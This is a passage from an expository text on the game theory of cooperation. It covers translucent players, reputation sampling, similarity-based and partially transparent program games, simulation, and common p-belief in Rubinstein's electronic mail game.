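Subjects in laboratory experiments are often anonymous and play over computers, so they have nothing to notice about each other. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are arguably inappropriate. They cite research in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. In other studies, people gave more and dropped less litter when they saw pictures of watching eyes, which may have made them feel more visible.

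With the further assumption that people's values of α and β cover the whole range from 0 to 1, the model reproduces these regularities from experiments:

| Game | When people cooperate more |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | The benefit is larger or the cost smaller |
| Traveler's Dilemma: two people claim compensation, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense | The bonus is smaller |
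| Public goods game: contributions to a pool grow and everyone shares them equally | The return is higher or there are more players |
| Price competition: the cheapest seller gets all the customers | There are fewer sellers or the minimum price is lower |

Suppose that each dollar contributed in a public goods game returns 50 cents to every player, and that αβ is 0.1. Under the model, a player should then contribute only in groups of at least 11. Each of the other players might separately notice a switch from contributing to keeping the money, and stop contributing too, so the switch costs more in a larger group.

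The model can also give plausible rates of cooperation, but only with extra assumptions. If everyone intended to cooperate, and α and β were spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, about 30 per cent would cooperate with the payoffs used here, and about 67 per cent if the benefit were ten times the cost. Capraro and Halpern report an experimental rate close to 80 per cent at that ratio. One rival theory, in which people choose better acts more often but make random mistakes, can't predict rates above 50 per cent. Another, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also reproduces all the regularities in the table.

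Capraro and Halpern also offer an explanation for Shafir and Tversky's finding that people cooperate more when they don't know the other player's choice. Once a player knows that choice, revealing an intention to defect can't change it. If this is right, the effect should also disappear when a computer has fixed its moves in advance, but in Hristova and Grinberg's small experiments, fixing the moves wasn't enough to remove it. Translucency probably isn't the whole explanation, and Capraro and Halpern don't claim that it is. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured α.

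Their full paper also describes an equilibrium in which players' beliefs about how others behave are correct. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be equilibria of this kind, but an outcome where only one player cooperates can't, because the cooperator would know that the other defects and β would be 0. However, a player who always cooperates never finds out whether others would have noticed a switch to defection, so a mistaken α can survive in the same way as a mistaken y.

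### Seeing a few of a stranger's past actions

Often the only evidence about a stranger is how they have treated other people. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) models a large population whose members meet at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Before each game, a player sees k actions drawn at random from the partner's past games with others. The players care about their long-run average payoff.

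Heller and Mohlin add a small share of committed agents, who follow fixed strategies whether or not these pay. Earlier theorists showed that, without such agents, cooperation can be an equilibrium in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because some strategies keep players exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. But when some agents behave differently from the rest, a partner who has defected in the past is more likely to defect now, so players are no longer indifferent. Committed agents also undermine another mechanism, in which anyone who meets a defector defects forever after. If even one agent always defects, players come to expect that defection has already begun to spread.

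The outcome then depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. If it gains more against a cooperator, players do best to defect when their partner has a good record. Players who sometimes cooperate therefore tend to defect against good partners, and someone who always defects does better than they do. Under a mild condition on the committed agents, universal defection is the only equilibrium that remains.

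Cooperation can survive if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator and each player sees a sample of k past actions by their partner, where k is at least two. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample contains no defections and defects against one whose sample contains two or more. After a single defection, some players cooperate and others defect. If nobody punished a single defection, players could defect occasionally at almost no risk, since a partner would rarely see two defections in one sample. But if everyone punished it, each defection would lead to k others on average, and defection would spread through the population.

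The standard payoffs lie on the boundary, because defecting gains 1 against either kind of partner. Heller and Mohlin show that the same pattern can still support cooperation at these payoffs. On average, k later partners see each defection. If a share q of players defect after seeing one, the defector loses 3kq in payoff from lost cooperation. This loss equals the gain of 1 when q is 1/(3k), or one player in six when k is 2. The total loss of future cooperation, kq, is then 1/3, the same threshold as before.

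Cooperation on this boundary is fragile. Defecting gains the same amount whether the partner cooperates or defects, so players have no strict reason to save their defections for partners with bad records. Heller and Mohlin find that only universal defection is evolutionarily stable, meaning that any small group that adopts another strategy does worse. Cooperation can be stable if a lone cooperator gets −1.1 instead of −1, because defecting then gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. If a lone cooperator gets −0.9, only universal defection survives.

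Cooperation is easier to sustain under the standard payoffs when players learn more about the context of past games. Suppose they see whether each past game ended in mutual cooperation or in conflict, but not who caused the conflict. Cooperation can then survive if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is less than half of what the cooperator loses. With the standard payoffs, the defector gains 1 and the cooperator loses 3, so the condition holds. Players now also have a strict incentive to defect only against likely defectors, because a game with a defector is recorded as a conflict anyway and defecting in it does no further damage to their reputation.

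If players see only how a partner treated cooperators, not how it treated defectors, cooperation can survive in every Prisoner's Dilemma. This is close to the information that Wärneryd considers necessary. But all these results depend on future games. Within a single meeting, the partner's choice doesn't depend on the player's own, so x equals y, and a player who will never play again should defect.

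## Programs that receive a signal instead of source code

When a program receives a signal about the program it is playing against, the other player may be able to change that signal by submitting a different program. Even a signal that reveals far less than the source code can therefore make one program's move depend on what the other player submits. A player's past record, by contrast, stays the same whatever the player does in the present game.

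### A single number for the difference

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), two players each submit a policy that chooses a move for them. The policies can't read each other, and each sees only one number, which measures how much they differ and may include random noise. The number might come from a mediator that both players trust, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code base.

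In the simplest example, each policy consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold, and otherwise defects. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn independently for each policy, uniformly between 0 and 1. The payoffs in the paper depend on a parameter G, which is how much one player's cooperation is worth to the other player. When G is 3, each payoff is 1 higher than the corresponding payoff used here.

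If both thresholds are 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate and each player gets 2. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold to 0.9. Both policies now receive a signal of 0.1 plus noise. Player 2's policy cooperates if its noise is at most 0.9, which happens 90 per cent of the time. Player 1's policy cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8. Player 1 therefore saves 0.2 in costs but loses 0.3 in benefits, and its payoff falls to 1.9.

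| Player 1's threshold (player 2's is 1) | Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 100% | 90% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Neither player gains by moving away from a threshold of 1, so this is an equilibrium. A player who lowers its threshold reduces the other's cooperation half as fast as its own. These policies need that ratio to be at least a third, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers did, because a player gains three times as much from the other's cooperation as it loses by cooperating itself. If it gained less than twice as much, it would benefit from lowering its threshold.

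A follower of CDT can accept all this, since the threshold a player submits helps cause the number the other policy receives. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately analyse the game from the point of view of the players who design the policies, which avoids the dispute over what an agent should do against its replica. The policy cannot reconsider, so the critics' objection to Gauthier's second step doesn't apply.

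Besides full cooperation, any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 form an equilibrium, so the players can get stuck at 0.4, where each cooperates 40 per cent of the time and earns 0.8. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both policies always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

### Noise, richer policies and faked readings

In this example, the amount of noise does not affect how hard it is to cooperate. If the noise doubles, the players can double their thresholds, and every probability stays the same.

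The equilibria depend on the shape of the noise. If the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because a policy that cooperates at every possible reading cooperates unconditionally. For noise with a single peak, such as the normal distribution, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues solve the case where cooperating gives the other player twice what the cooperator gives up. The equilibria are then the pairs of equal thresholds no higher than the peak, so with normal noise the players cooperate at most half of the time. With the standard payoffs, the same calculation allows thresholds up to about 1.7 standard deviations above the peak, so the players can cooperate up to about 96 per cent of the time.

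A threshold policy has only one number to adjust, which limits how a player can cheat. If a policy can instead assign any probability of cooperating to each reading, a player can cooperate less at the readings that will actually occur and leave the rest of the policy unchanged so that it still looks similar.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* gives a condition under which cooperation survives noise in the signal. For example, suppose each program sees a reading equal to the difference between the two policies plus noise drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.5. The difference is the average gap between the policies' probabilities of cooperating, taken over all readings from 0 to 1. If both policies cooperate with certainty at a reading of 0, and the probability falls linearly to 0 at a reading of 1, then two copies see only readings between 0 and 0.5, and each cooperates 75 per cent of the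 time on average.

If a player lowers its cooperation by 0.02 throughout that lower half, the average gap is 0.01. This raises both policies' readings by 0.01, which lowers each one's cooperation by another 0.01. The player gains 0.03 by cooperating 0.03 less and loses 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 because the other player cooperates 0.01 less, so it breaks even. If the policies became less cooperative more gradually as the reading rose, the player would gain from this change. To prevent this, a policy must react sharply to small differences, but that makes it less tolerant of noise.

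Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also describe a variant in which each player tries to fake the reading so that the other's policy receives 0. Suppose the attempt fails with probability p, in which case the other policy receives the normal reading. If both thresholds are 1 and one player switches to always defecting, the other cooperates only when the fake succeeds. The defector then earns 3(1 − p) on average, compared with 2 for keeping the threshold of 1. Cooperation therefore remains an equilibrium as long as fakes fail at least a third of the time.

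The signal can sustain cooperation in equilibrium only if it depends on the policies themselves. If policies see only labels that players choose freely, both players defect in every equilibrium, because a defector can choose the same label as a cooperator, as with Wärneryd's green beard. In simulated evolving populations, some cooperation can still persist because new labels keep appearing among cooperators before defectors copy them, though cooperation under each label eventually disappears.

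### Which outcomes the signal allows

With a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support every equilibrium outcome that full access to source code supports. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any two-player game in which the players may submit all threshold policies, which play one strategy if the number is at or below a threshold and another if it is above. They show that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference if and only if it meets Tennenholtz's condition that each player gets at least as much as it can guarantee itself.

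We can build such an equilibrium by choosing one policy for each player and setting the signal to 0 if the players submit exactly these policies and to 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its part of the agreed outcome if it receives 0 and punishes the other player if it receives 1. A player who switches to a different policy triggers the punishment, just as a changed program does against CliqueBot.

But this "measure of difference" need not measure difference in any ordinary sense. It could support the earlier example, where one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time, for payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4. To do so, it must be 0 for these two policies, even though they behave differently, and 1 for two copies of the same policy.

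A second theorem excludes such lopsided outcomes by restricting both the game and the measure. It applies to threshold policies under these assumptions:

- The game is symmetric, and each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on its own move and another that depends on the other's. The standard payoffs fit, since cooperating always costs 1 and always gives the other player 3.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than its own copy does.
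- The measure treats the two players alike, both as the ones whose policies it compares and as the ones who see the result.
- High readings are uninformative. A player can choose any strategy it likes while still looking as different as possible to the other policy.

Under these assumptions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players cooperate equally often.

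The proof's main step is that the player who gets less could submit a copy of the other's policy. In the lopsided example, the player earning 0.8 could copy the policy that cooperates 60 per cent of the time. Two copies look at least as similar as the original pair did, so each would cooperate at least 60 per cent of the time and earn at least 1.2. The original outcome therefore wasn't an equilibrium.

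The theorem partly answers Nesov's worry that agents who share a decision theory may still disagree about how to divide the gains. It doesn't help when players who cooperate still have gains to divide. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues construct a game where two players who cooperate must also choose roles, one worth 3 and the other 1. Players with similar policies can both avoid defecting, but either may end up with the better role.

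The assumption that both players see equally good signals also matters. Suppose that player 1 always recognises a copy, while player 2 mistakes a copy for a different policy 10 per cent of the time and then defects. Player 1 gets 1.7 and player 2 gets 2.1, and this is an equilibrium because either player would lose its whole payoff by switching. The player with worse information does better because its mistakes make it defect occasionally, and the other player has to tolerate this.

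### Teaching policies to use the number

These theorems show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not that a learning agent would find one. To test whether one would, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues made the moves hard to learn. In their version of the game, a move is a function that turns ten numbers into three. One function counts as full cooperation, another as full defection, and the rest fall in between. Full cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect.

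The policies were neural networks with about 9,000 adjustable parameters. Each network received a noisy measure of how much its outputs differed from the other's. The networks trained by alternating best response. One adjusted its parameters to do better against the other, which stayed fixed, and then they swapped roles.

The networks learned to defect when they started from random points. In all 26 runs, at least one player ended with a payoff below −5, and the average payoff was about −5.26. Defecting is the best response unless the other network already treats similar policies better, and a random network is very unlikely to do that by chance.

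The team therefore gave the networks preliminary training, which they called "cooperate against copies and defect against random". Each network learned to do well against an exact copy of itself and against a randomly generated network. In all 28 runs, the network learned to cooperate at low readings and to move towards defection as the reading rose.

The pretrained networks then trained against each other by alternating best response as before. In 26 of the 28 runs they settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, which is what two players would earn if each cooperated about 56 per cent of the time. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. The two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average, as expected from the theorem on equal payoffs.

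To test whether these policies were in equilibrium, the team made 10,000 small random changes to each trained network. In all but one of the successful runs, none of the changes improved the network's payoff. This is good evidence that small changes don't help, but a very different policy might still do better.

The team also tried a method in which each network accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. This can lead to cooperation without the preliminary training, but not reliably. With one of the more successful settings, both players were doing better than under mutual defection at the end of 12 out of 20 runs, but they had done so throughout the last 5,000 steps in only 5 of those 12. Preliminary training worked far more consistently, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues warn that learning to tell copies from random networks may not prepare a policy to recognise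 an opponent trained to exploit it.

### Receiving a belief about the other program

A single number can indicate how similar the other program is, but not what it does. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of partial transparency, a program instead receives a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. A transparency map τ, which is a function from programs to beliefs, determines these probabilities. If the other player submits q, one's own program receives τ(q) as input.

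If τ(q) assigns probability 1 to q for every program q, the model reduces to the program game with full access to source code. If τ gives the same belief for every program, the model reduces to the original game, because the input reveals nothing. Between these extremes, τ might reflect what one could learn from a few queries or from knowing which company built the other program.

Duclaux and colleagues adapt DupocBot to this setting by adding a caution level α between 0 and 1. The cautious version works as follows.

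1. Go through every program to which the belief gives some probability.
2. For each one, search for a proof that it would cooperate if it were certain that it was facing this cautious DupocBot.
3. Add up the probabilities of the programs for which the search succeeds.
4. Cooperate if the total is at least α, and otherwise defect.

Unlike the original DupocBot, this version can cooperate with a program that defects. Suppose that it receives the same belief whether it faces its copy or a program that always defects, with a 60 per cent chance of the copy and a 40 per cent chance of the defector. With α at 0.5, it cooperates in both cases. Two copies earn 2 each, but against the defector, the cautious DupocBot earns −1 and the defector earns 3. With α at 0.8, it defects in both cases, which protects it from the defector but prevents cooperation with its copy.

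The proofs are valid, but they are about the programs in the belief, and the actual opponent may be a different program. Each proof also assumes that the program it describes is certain whom it faces. In the game, that program receives only a belief, and it may defect because its own evidence is too weak.

### Deviations that leave no trace

In that example, a player could replace the cautious DupocBot with a defector without changing the other program's input. Duclaux and colleagues call this an undetectable deviation. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, it could instead submit a program that makes that move on receiving that belief and looks exactly the same to the other player.

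If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are provably exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In a pure equilibrium, players do not randomise over which program to submit or which move to choose.

Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and player 2's program stays fixed. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same as its present one but makes the best move against the move player 2's program actually makes. Player 2's program then receives the same belief as before, so it makes the same move. Player 1's program also receives the same belief as before, because that belief depends only on what player 2 submitted. Player 1 therefore gets the payoff of its best move. But in equilibrium no change of program can raise a player's payoff, so player 1's original program must already make a best move.

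The same argument applies to player 2, so each player's move is a best response to the other's, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, two programs that always make the moves of such an equilibrium are in equilibrium under any transparency map, since neither player can gain by changing its move.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome if even one player can deviate undetectably. By the first half of the proof, that player must defect in any pure equilibrium. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating but could get at least 0 by submitting a program that always defects, so it defects too.

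Dai's case for building a defector assumed that a builder's choice of code doesn't affect how others treat its AI. The theorem states this assumption as an exact condition on what others can observe. Because it uses Nash equilibrium, it also assumes that the other player's program stays fixed when one player considers a change, which Yudkowsky disputed. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to two builders who follow EDT or FDT and think their choices of program are correlated.

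If one player sees only how the other's program behaves on a set of sample inputs, the program can behave well on all of them and deviate undetected on others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from the actual game. The ε program's simulations had to meet the same requirement.

A signal can also carry some information without affecting the result. For instance, it could reveal the language in which the other player wrote its program, as long as each language has both cooperative and defecting programs for every situation. The number of different signals is limited, however, because each group of programs that look the same must include at least one for each possible move. With eight admissible programs and two moves, a player can deviate undetectably only if the signals can lead the other player to at most four different beliefs.

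Removing undetectable deviations doesn't by itself produce cooperation, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every transparency map. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether a more informative map always preserves the outcomes that a less informative one supports, since programs may behave differently when their inputs change.

### Eight programs with partial information

Duclaux and colleagues simulated the game with the standard payoffs and eight programs to see how much information cooperation requires. Two programs always make the same move. Four others run the other program against fixed test opponents, and one of these, TitForTatBot, copies the other program's move against an unconditional cooperator. The last two are DupocBot and CupodBot. In the simulations with partial information, each program applies its usual rule to every program it considers possible and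 cooperates if the total probability it assigns to those it would cooperate with is at least α.

A player's belief gives more probability to programs close to the one the other player submitted. The two kinds of signal define closeness differently. With behavioural signals, two programs are close if they make the same moves against most of the eight programs. With syntactic signals, they are close if a few edits to the structure of one program's code would turn it into the other's.

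The transparency level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes on average. If all eight programs are equally likely at first, identifying one requires 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits. The team varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria for each value of t at nine levels of caution.

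To test which equilibrium a population would reach, they also simulated populations that started with random shares of the eight programs. A program's share grew if it earned more than the average. With full transparency, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

All of these populations included DupocBot, usually alongside unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBot. If a population contains only DupocBot and unconditional cooperators, at least a third of it must be DupocBot. Otherwise, a program that always defects would earn more than 2 on average by exploiting the unconditional cooperators.

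With partial transparency, cooperation appeared suddenly. At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when t was 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium rose with the level of caution:

| Caution level α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
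|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the programs are bold, a signal of how similar their code is supports cooperation with less information than a signal of how similar their behaviour is. The reverse is true when they are cautious.

A caution level of 1 requires certainty, so the programs need full transparency. With any less transparency, the belief gives some probability to every program on the list, including the one that always defects. A DupocBot with a caution level of 1 then never reaches a total of 1 and never cooperates.

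Above each threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, populations kept cycling among four of the programs, and both players cooperated in about 20 per cent of games over the long run.

The sudden jump is probably due largely to the design. The probabilities change gradually as transparency rises, but each program changes its move only when its total crosses α. Programs that responded more gradually might produce a smoother rise in cooperation.

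A bigger limitation is that both players know that the other's program is one of eight. Real agents can't usually list every program they might face, and adding even a couple of programs can affect the results. One test with full transparency added two "trolls", one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, so it benefits programs that always defect and puts DupocBot at a disadvantage. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100 to 97.5 per cent. Adding CIMCIC and another program that reasons about what its own move implies brought it back to 100 per cent.

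The results also depend on a convention for handling outcomes that nobody has been able to determine. One of the eight programs, DBot, does the opposite of what the other program does against a constant defector. DupocBot defects against a constant defector, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. But DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove that DBot will cooperate, which requires proving that its own search for a proof fails against the constant defector. Such a proof may be longer than the longest proof DupocBot considers. Whether it is short enough is related to an open problem in logic.

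Duclaux and colleagues assume for their main results that these proofs don't fit, so DupocBot defects against DBot. Under the opposite assumption, both programs cooperate, and 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation with full transparency. With partial transparency, full cooperation still occurs when transparency is high, but the single thresholds in the table no longer apply. At the higher caution levels, cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, but it becomes impossible again as transparency rises, until transparency is high enough to sustain it.

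### Paying to simulate the other player

So far the signal has been free, but an agent may have to give up some of its payoff for information about the other player's choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has no reason to do this to simulate the other's move unless it has committed to responding in some way, such as copying that move.

Simulation with a payoff penalty is more useful when one player can decide whether to deal with the other. Suppose player 1 can walk away, leaving both with 0, or trust player 2. If player 1 trusts, player 2 can cooperate, which leaves each of them with 2, or defect, which leaves player 1 with −1 and player 2 with 3. Without simulation, player 2 would defect, so player 1 walks away. Now suppose player 1 can give up 0.1 to learn player 2's move before deciding.

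In equilibrium, player 1 can't always simulate, because player 2 would then always cooperate and simulation would be unnecessary. It can't always trust either, because player 2 would then always defect. Player 1 simulates a third of the time and otherwise trusts without checking, so player 2 earns 2 whether it cooperates or defects. Player 2 defects 10 per cent of the time, so player 1 earns 1.7 whether it simulates or trusts. Both players do much better than they would without simulation. Some defection remains, as in Frank's account of people who go to the trouble of checking whether others are honest.

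*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) also describes an equilibrium where the first player is indifferent between simulating and trusting, and the second is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Simulation doesn't always help, however. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is computationally hard in general to decide whether simulation creates an equilibrium that improves on every equilibrium of the original game.

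### Private facts and conditional disclosure

Agents may also have private information about things other than their programs. Suppose one player's cooperation is worth either 3 or 0.5 to the other, with equal probability, and still lowers the cooperator's own payoff by 1. Each program learns its own player's value only after submission. If both programs always cooperate, each player earns an average of 1.75 − 1 = 0.75. If they could share their values honestly and cooperate only when the other's value is 3, each would earn an average of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

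If programs simply announced their values, a program whose value is 0.5 could claim 3 and receive a benefit worth less to it than what the other player gives up to provide it. A program might therefore disclose its value only to a program that will disclose its own honestly and act on both values as agreed. If the programs can read each other's source code, each can check whether the other will do this before revealing anything, and defect if it won't.

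DiGiovanni and Clifton study commitments of this general kind in their work on conditional information disclosure. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), their approach requires agents to reveal their models' source code, which may be impractical. Without the code, an agent needs another way to verify that the other side will report honestly and keep the agreement.

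## Doubt about what the other agent believes

A conditional cooperator can meet another agent that runs exactly the same procedure and still get −1. The other agent also cooperates only if it is confident enough about whom it faces, and it defects if its evidence is too poor. So an agent has to estimate what the other believes as well as how it decides. The other agent has the same problem, so its beliefs about the first agent's beliefs matter too. This is why Dai and Yudkowsky's condition for cooperation among TDT agents required everyone to know what share of the group were TDT agents.

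Suppose half of all agents are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect. Not knowing which kind it has met needn't by itself stop an agent from cooperating, since the chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is one half and conditional cooperators need only one third.

An agent may also not know what information the other has. Suppose a census has established that half of all agents are conditional cooperators, but not everyone has seen the result. Conditional cooperators that haven't seen it think their kind is rare, so they defect. Let r be the probability that a fellow conditional cooperator is confident enough to cooperate. Then x = r/2, and the 1/3 condition becomes

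r/2 > 1/3, or r > 2/3.

For any share f of conditional cooperators, r must exceed 1/(3f). This threshold is 0.37 if nine agents in ten are conditional cooperators and 0.83 if four in ten are. Both figures assume that y is 0, which is the most favourable case. If some agents would cooperate even when this one defects, r must be higher.

Finally, two conditional cooperators may both have seen the census without either knowing that the other has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who all come to class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think she is the only one who knows. Two agents in this position both defect and get 0, although both know that half of all agents are conditional cooperators. They could have earned 2 if each had known what the other knew.

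### Common knowledge and common p-belief

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, if a student tells the whole class that the instructor will be late, that fact becomes common knowledge among the students.

An old puzzle shows how much doubt about what others believe can matter. Two of the guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other's face but not her own, so both know that somebody is messy. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy guests have wiped their faces. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each messy guest then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces and would have reached for a napkin. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Both already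 knew what the cook announced, but neither knew that the other knew it until he said it.

Agents without contact rarely hear the same announcement. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, add that most of what people know about the world comes from sources that might be wrong. Cooperation would hardly ever happen if it required common knowledge of such facts.

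Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a weaker condition than common knowledge, called common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When p is 1, this amounts to common knowledge.

*Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) replaces the endless series of statements, which nobody could check one by one, with an equivalent test devised by Monderer and Samet. A situation F is "p-evident" if, whenever F obtains, both agents give F a probability of at least p. E is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident situation obtains in which both agents give E a probability of at least p.

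### Why 0.8 does not shrink to 0.64

Suppose each conditional cooperator has an independent 80 per cent chance of seeing the census, and all of them know this. An agent that has seen it gives another conditional cooperator an 80 per cent chance of having seen it too. The agent might then reason, "The other is only 80 per cent sure of me, so there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance that it has seen the census and can count on me. One level further up, the chance is about 0.51." An agent that reasoned this way would defect, because 0.64 is below 2/3.

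This reasoning counts the same doubt twice. This agent is unsure whether the other agent has seen the census. But anyone who has seen the census gives the other agent an 80 per cent chance of having seen it too. The probability that the other agent has seen the census and is 80 per cent sure that this agent has seen it is therefore 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 at every further level of beliefs about beliefs.

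To apply the test, let F be the situation in which both conditional cooperators have seen the census. Whenever F holds, both give it a probability of 0.8, so F is 0.8-evident. In F it is common 0.8-belief that half of all agents are conditional cooperators, and 0.8 is above 2/3. If everyone who has seen the census cooperates, x is 0.4 and cooperating is worth 0.2.

The figure of 0.64 is the probability that two independent pieces of news both arrive. It would matter if a conditional cooperator waited to cooperate until a second message confirmed that the other agent had seen the census.

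The opposite mistake is to check each level of belief separately and conclude that common p-belief holds. Common p-belief requires agents to assign at least the required probability to all the levels being true together. In one of Morris's examples, the required probability is 0.6 and an agent thinks that three situations are equally likely. The other agent believes the fact in question in the first and second situations, and believes that this agent believes it in the second and third. Each of these claims has a probability of 2/3, but both are true only in the second situation, which has a probability of 1/3.

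Morris shows that this gap can be so large that a fact almost always passes the level-by-level test at 0.999 without ever being common 0.501-belief. His example with these figures has about 5 × 10¹³²¹³ possible situations, so it is hardly a natural case. However, he proves only that such an example needs at least nine situations.

Common p-belief is the relevant test for rational action. Morris considers two players who both gain if they act together in the right circumstances, while a player who acts alone loses. Let p be how confident a player must be that the other will act for acting to be worthwhile. Suppose each player rules out acts that can't be best, then rules out more acts on the assumption that the other has done the same. A player can then act only if it assigns a probability of at least p to its being common p-belief that circumstances are right. Conditional cooperators with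 y = 0 play a game of this kind among themselves, and p is 2/3 when they make up half of the population.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that two players can know a fact to any finite number of levels and still act quite differently from players who have common knowledge of it. At first, only one of his players knows which of two games they are playing. Their computers then exchange messages automatically, and any message may get lost.

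Two possible census results can replace Rubinstein's two games. Agent A learns whether the share of conditional cooperators is one half or far too low for cooperation. If it is one half, A's computer sends a message to agent B. B's computer acknowledges the message, A's computer acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on until a message gets lost. Defectors' computers do the same, so neither agent can learn anything about the other's procedure from the messages.

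Suppose each message gets lost with probability ε. If an agent's last message gets no reply, either the message never arrived, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that it arrived is therefore

(1 − ε)ε / [ε + (1 − ε)ε] = (1 − ε)/(2 − ε).

This is 0.474 when ε is 0.1 and 0.497 when ε is 0.01. It approaches one half as the channel becomes more reliable but never reaches it.

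Suppose ε is 0.1 and both agents initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that the share is too low. Cooperation then unravels as follows.

1. B receives no message. The probability that the share is too low is now 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.71. Even if A would cooperate whenever it is a conditional cooperator and the share is one half, B has only a 0.29 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14 chance of meeting cooperation. B defects.
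2. A knows that the share is one half but gets no reply. There is a 0.474 chance that its message arrived. If it didn't arrive, B defects by step 1. A fellow conditional cooperator therefore cooperates with a probability of at most 0.474, which is below 2/3. A defects.
3. B has received A's message, but its acknowledgement gets no reply. There is again a 0.474 chance that the acknowledgement arrived. If it didn't, A is in the position described in step 2 and defects. B defects.
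4. A has received one acknowledgement, but its next message gets no reply. If that message got lost, B is in the position described in step 3 and defects. A defects, and the same argument applies to every later message.

So the agents defect even after exchanging a thousand messages. Each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge, but an agent always believes with probability above 1/2 that its last message was lost. Morris and Shin show that the fact never becomes common p-belief under this procedure for any p of 1/2 or more.

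The acknowledgements prevent cooperation. If A's computer sends one message and B's computer never replies, A is 90 per cent sure that the message arrived. That is above 2/3, so A can cooperate, which is worth 3 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.35. If B receives the message, it can count on A to cooperate if A is a conditional cooperator, so cooperating is worth 0.5 to B. When the message arrives, the share is common 0.9-belief. Morris concludes more generally that better information can reduce the degree of common p-belief, and with it the chance of joint action.

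Unravelling also stops if the required belief is low enough. When conditional cooperators make up 90 per cent of the population instead of half, each needs only 0.37 confidence in a fellow. A's 0.474 is then enough for it to cooperate without a reply. Morris and Shin report a theorem, due to Atsushi Kajii and Morris, that covers every way of exchanging information. If a fact has a prior probability of 1 − δ and p is below 1/2, the fact is common p-belief with a probability of at least

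1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

With δ = 0.05 and p = 0.37, this is about 88 per cent. The theorem assumes that both agents start from the same prior, but strangers may not.

Morris and Shin use the example of two generals who must attack together, and note that the argument holds only if each general decides after hearing from the messengers. If the generals could commit to a rule beforehand, they would nearly always attack together when they should, even though their interests differ slightly.

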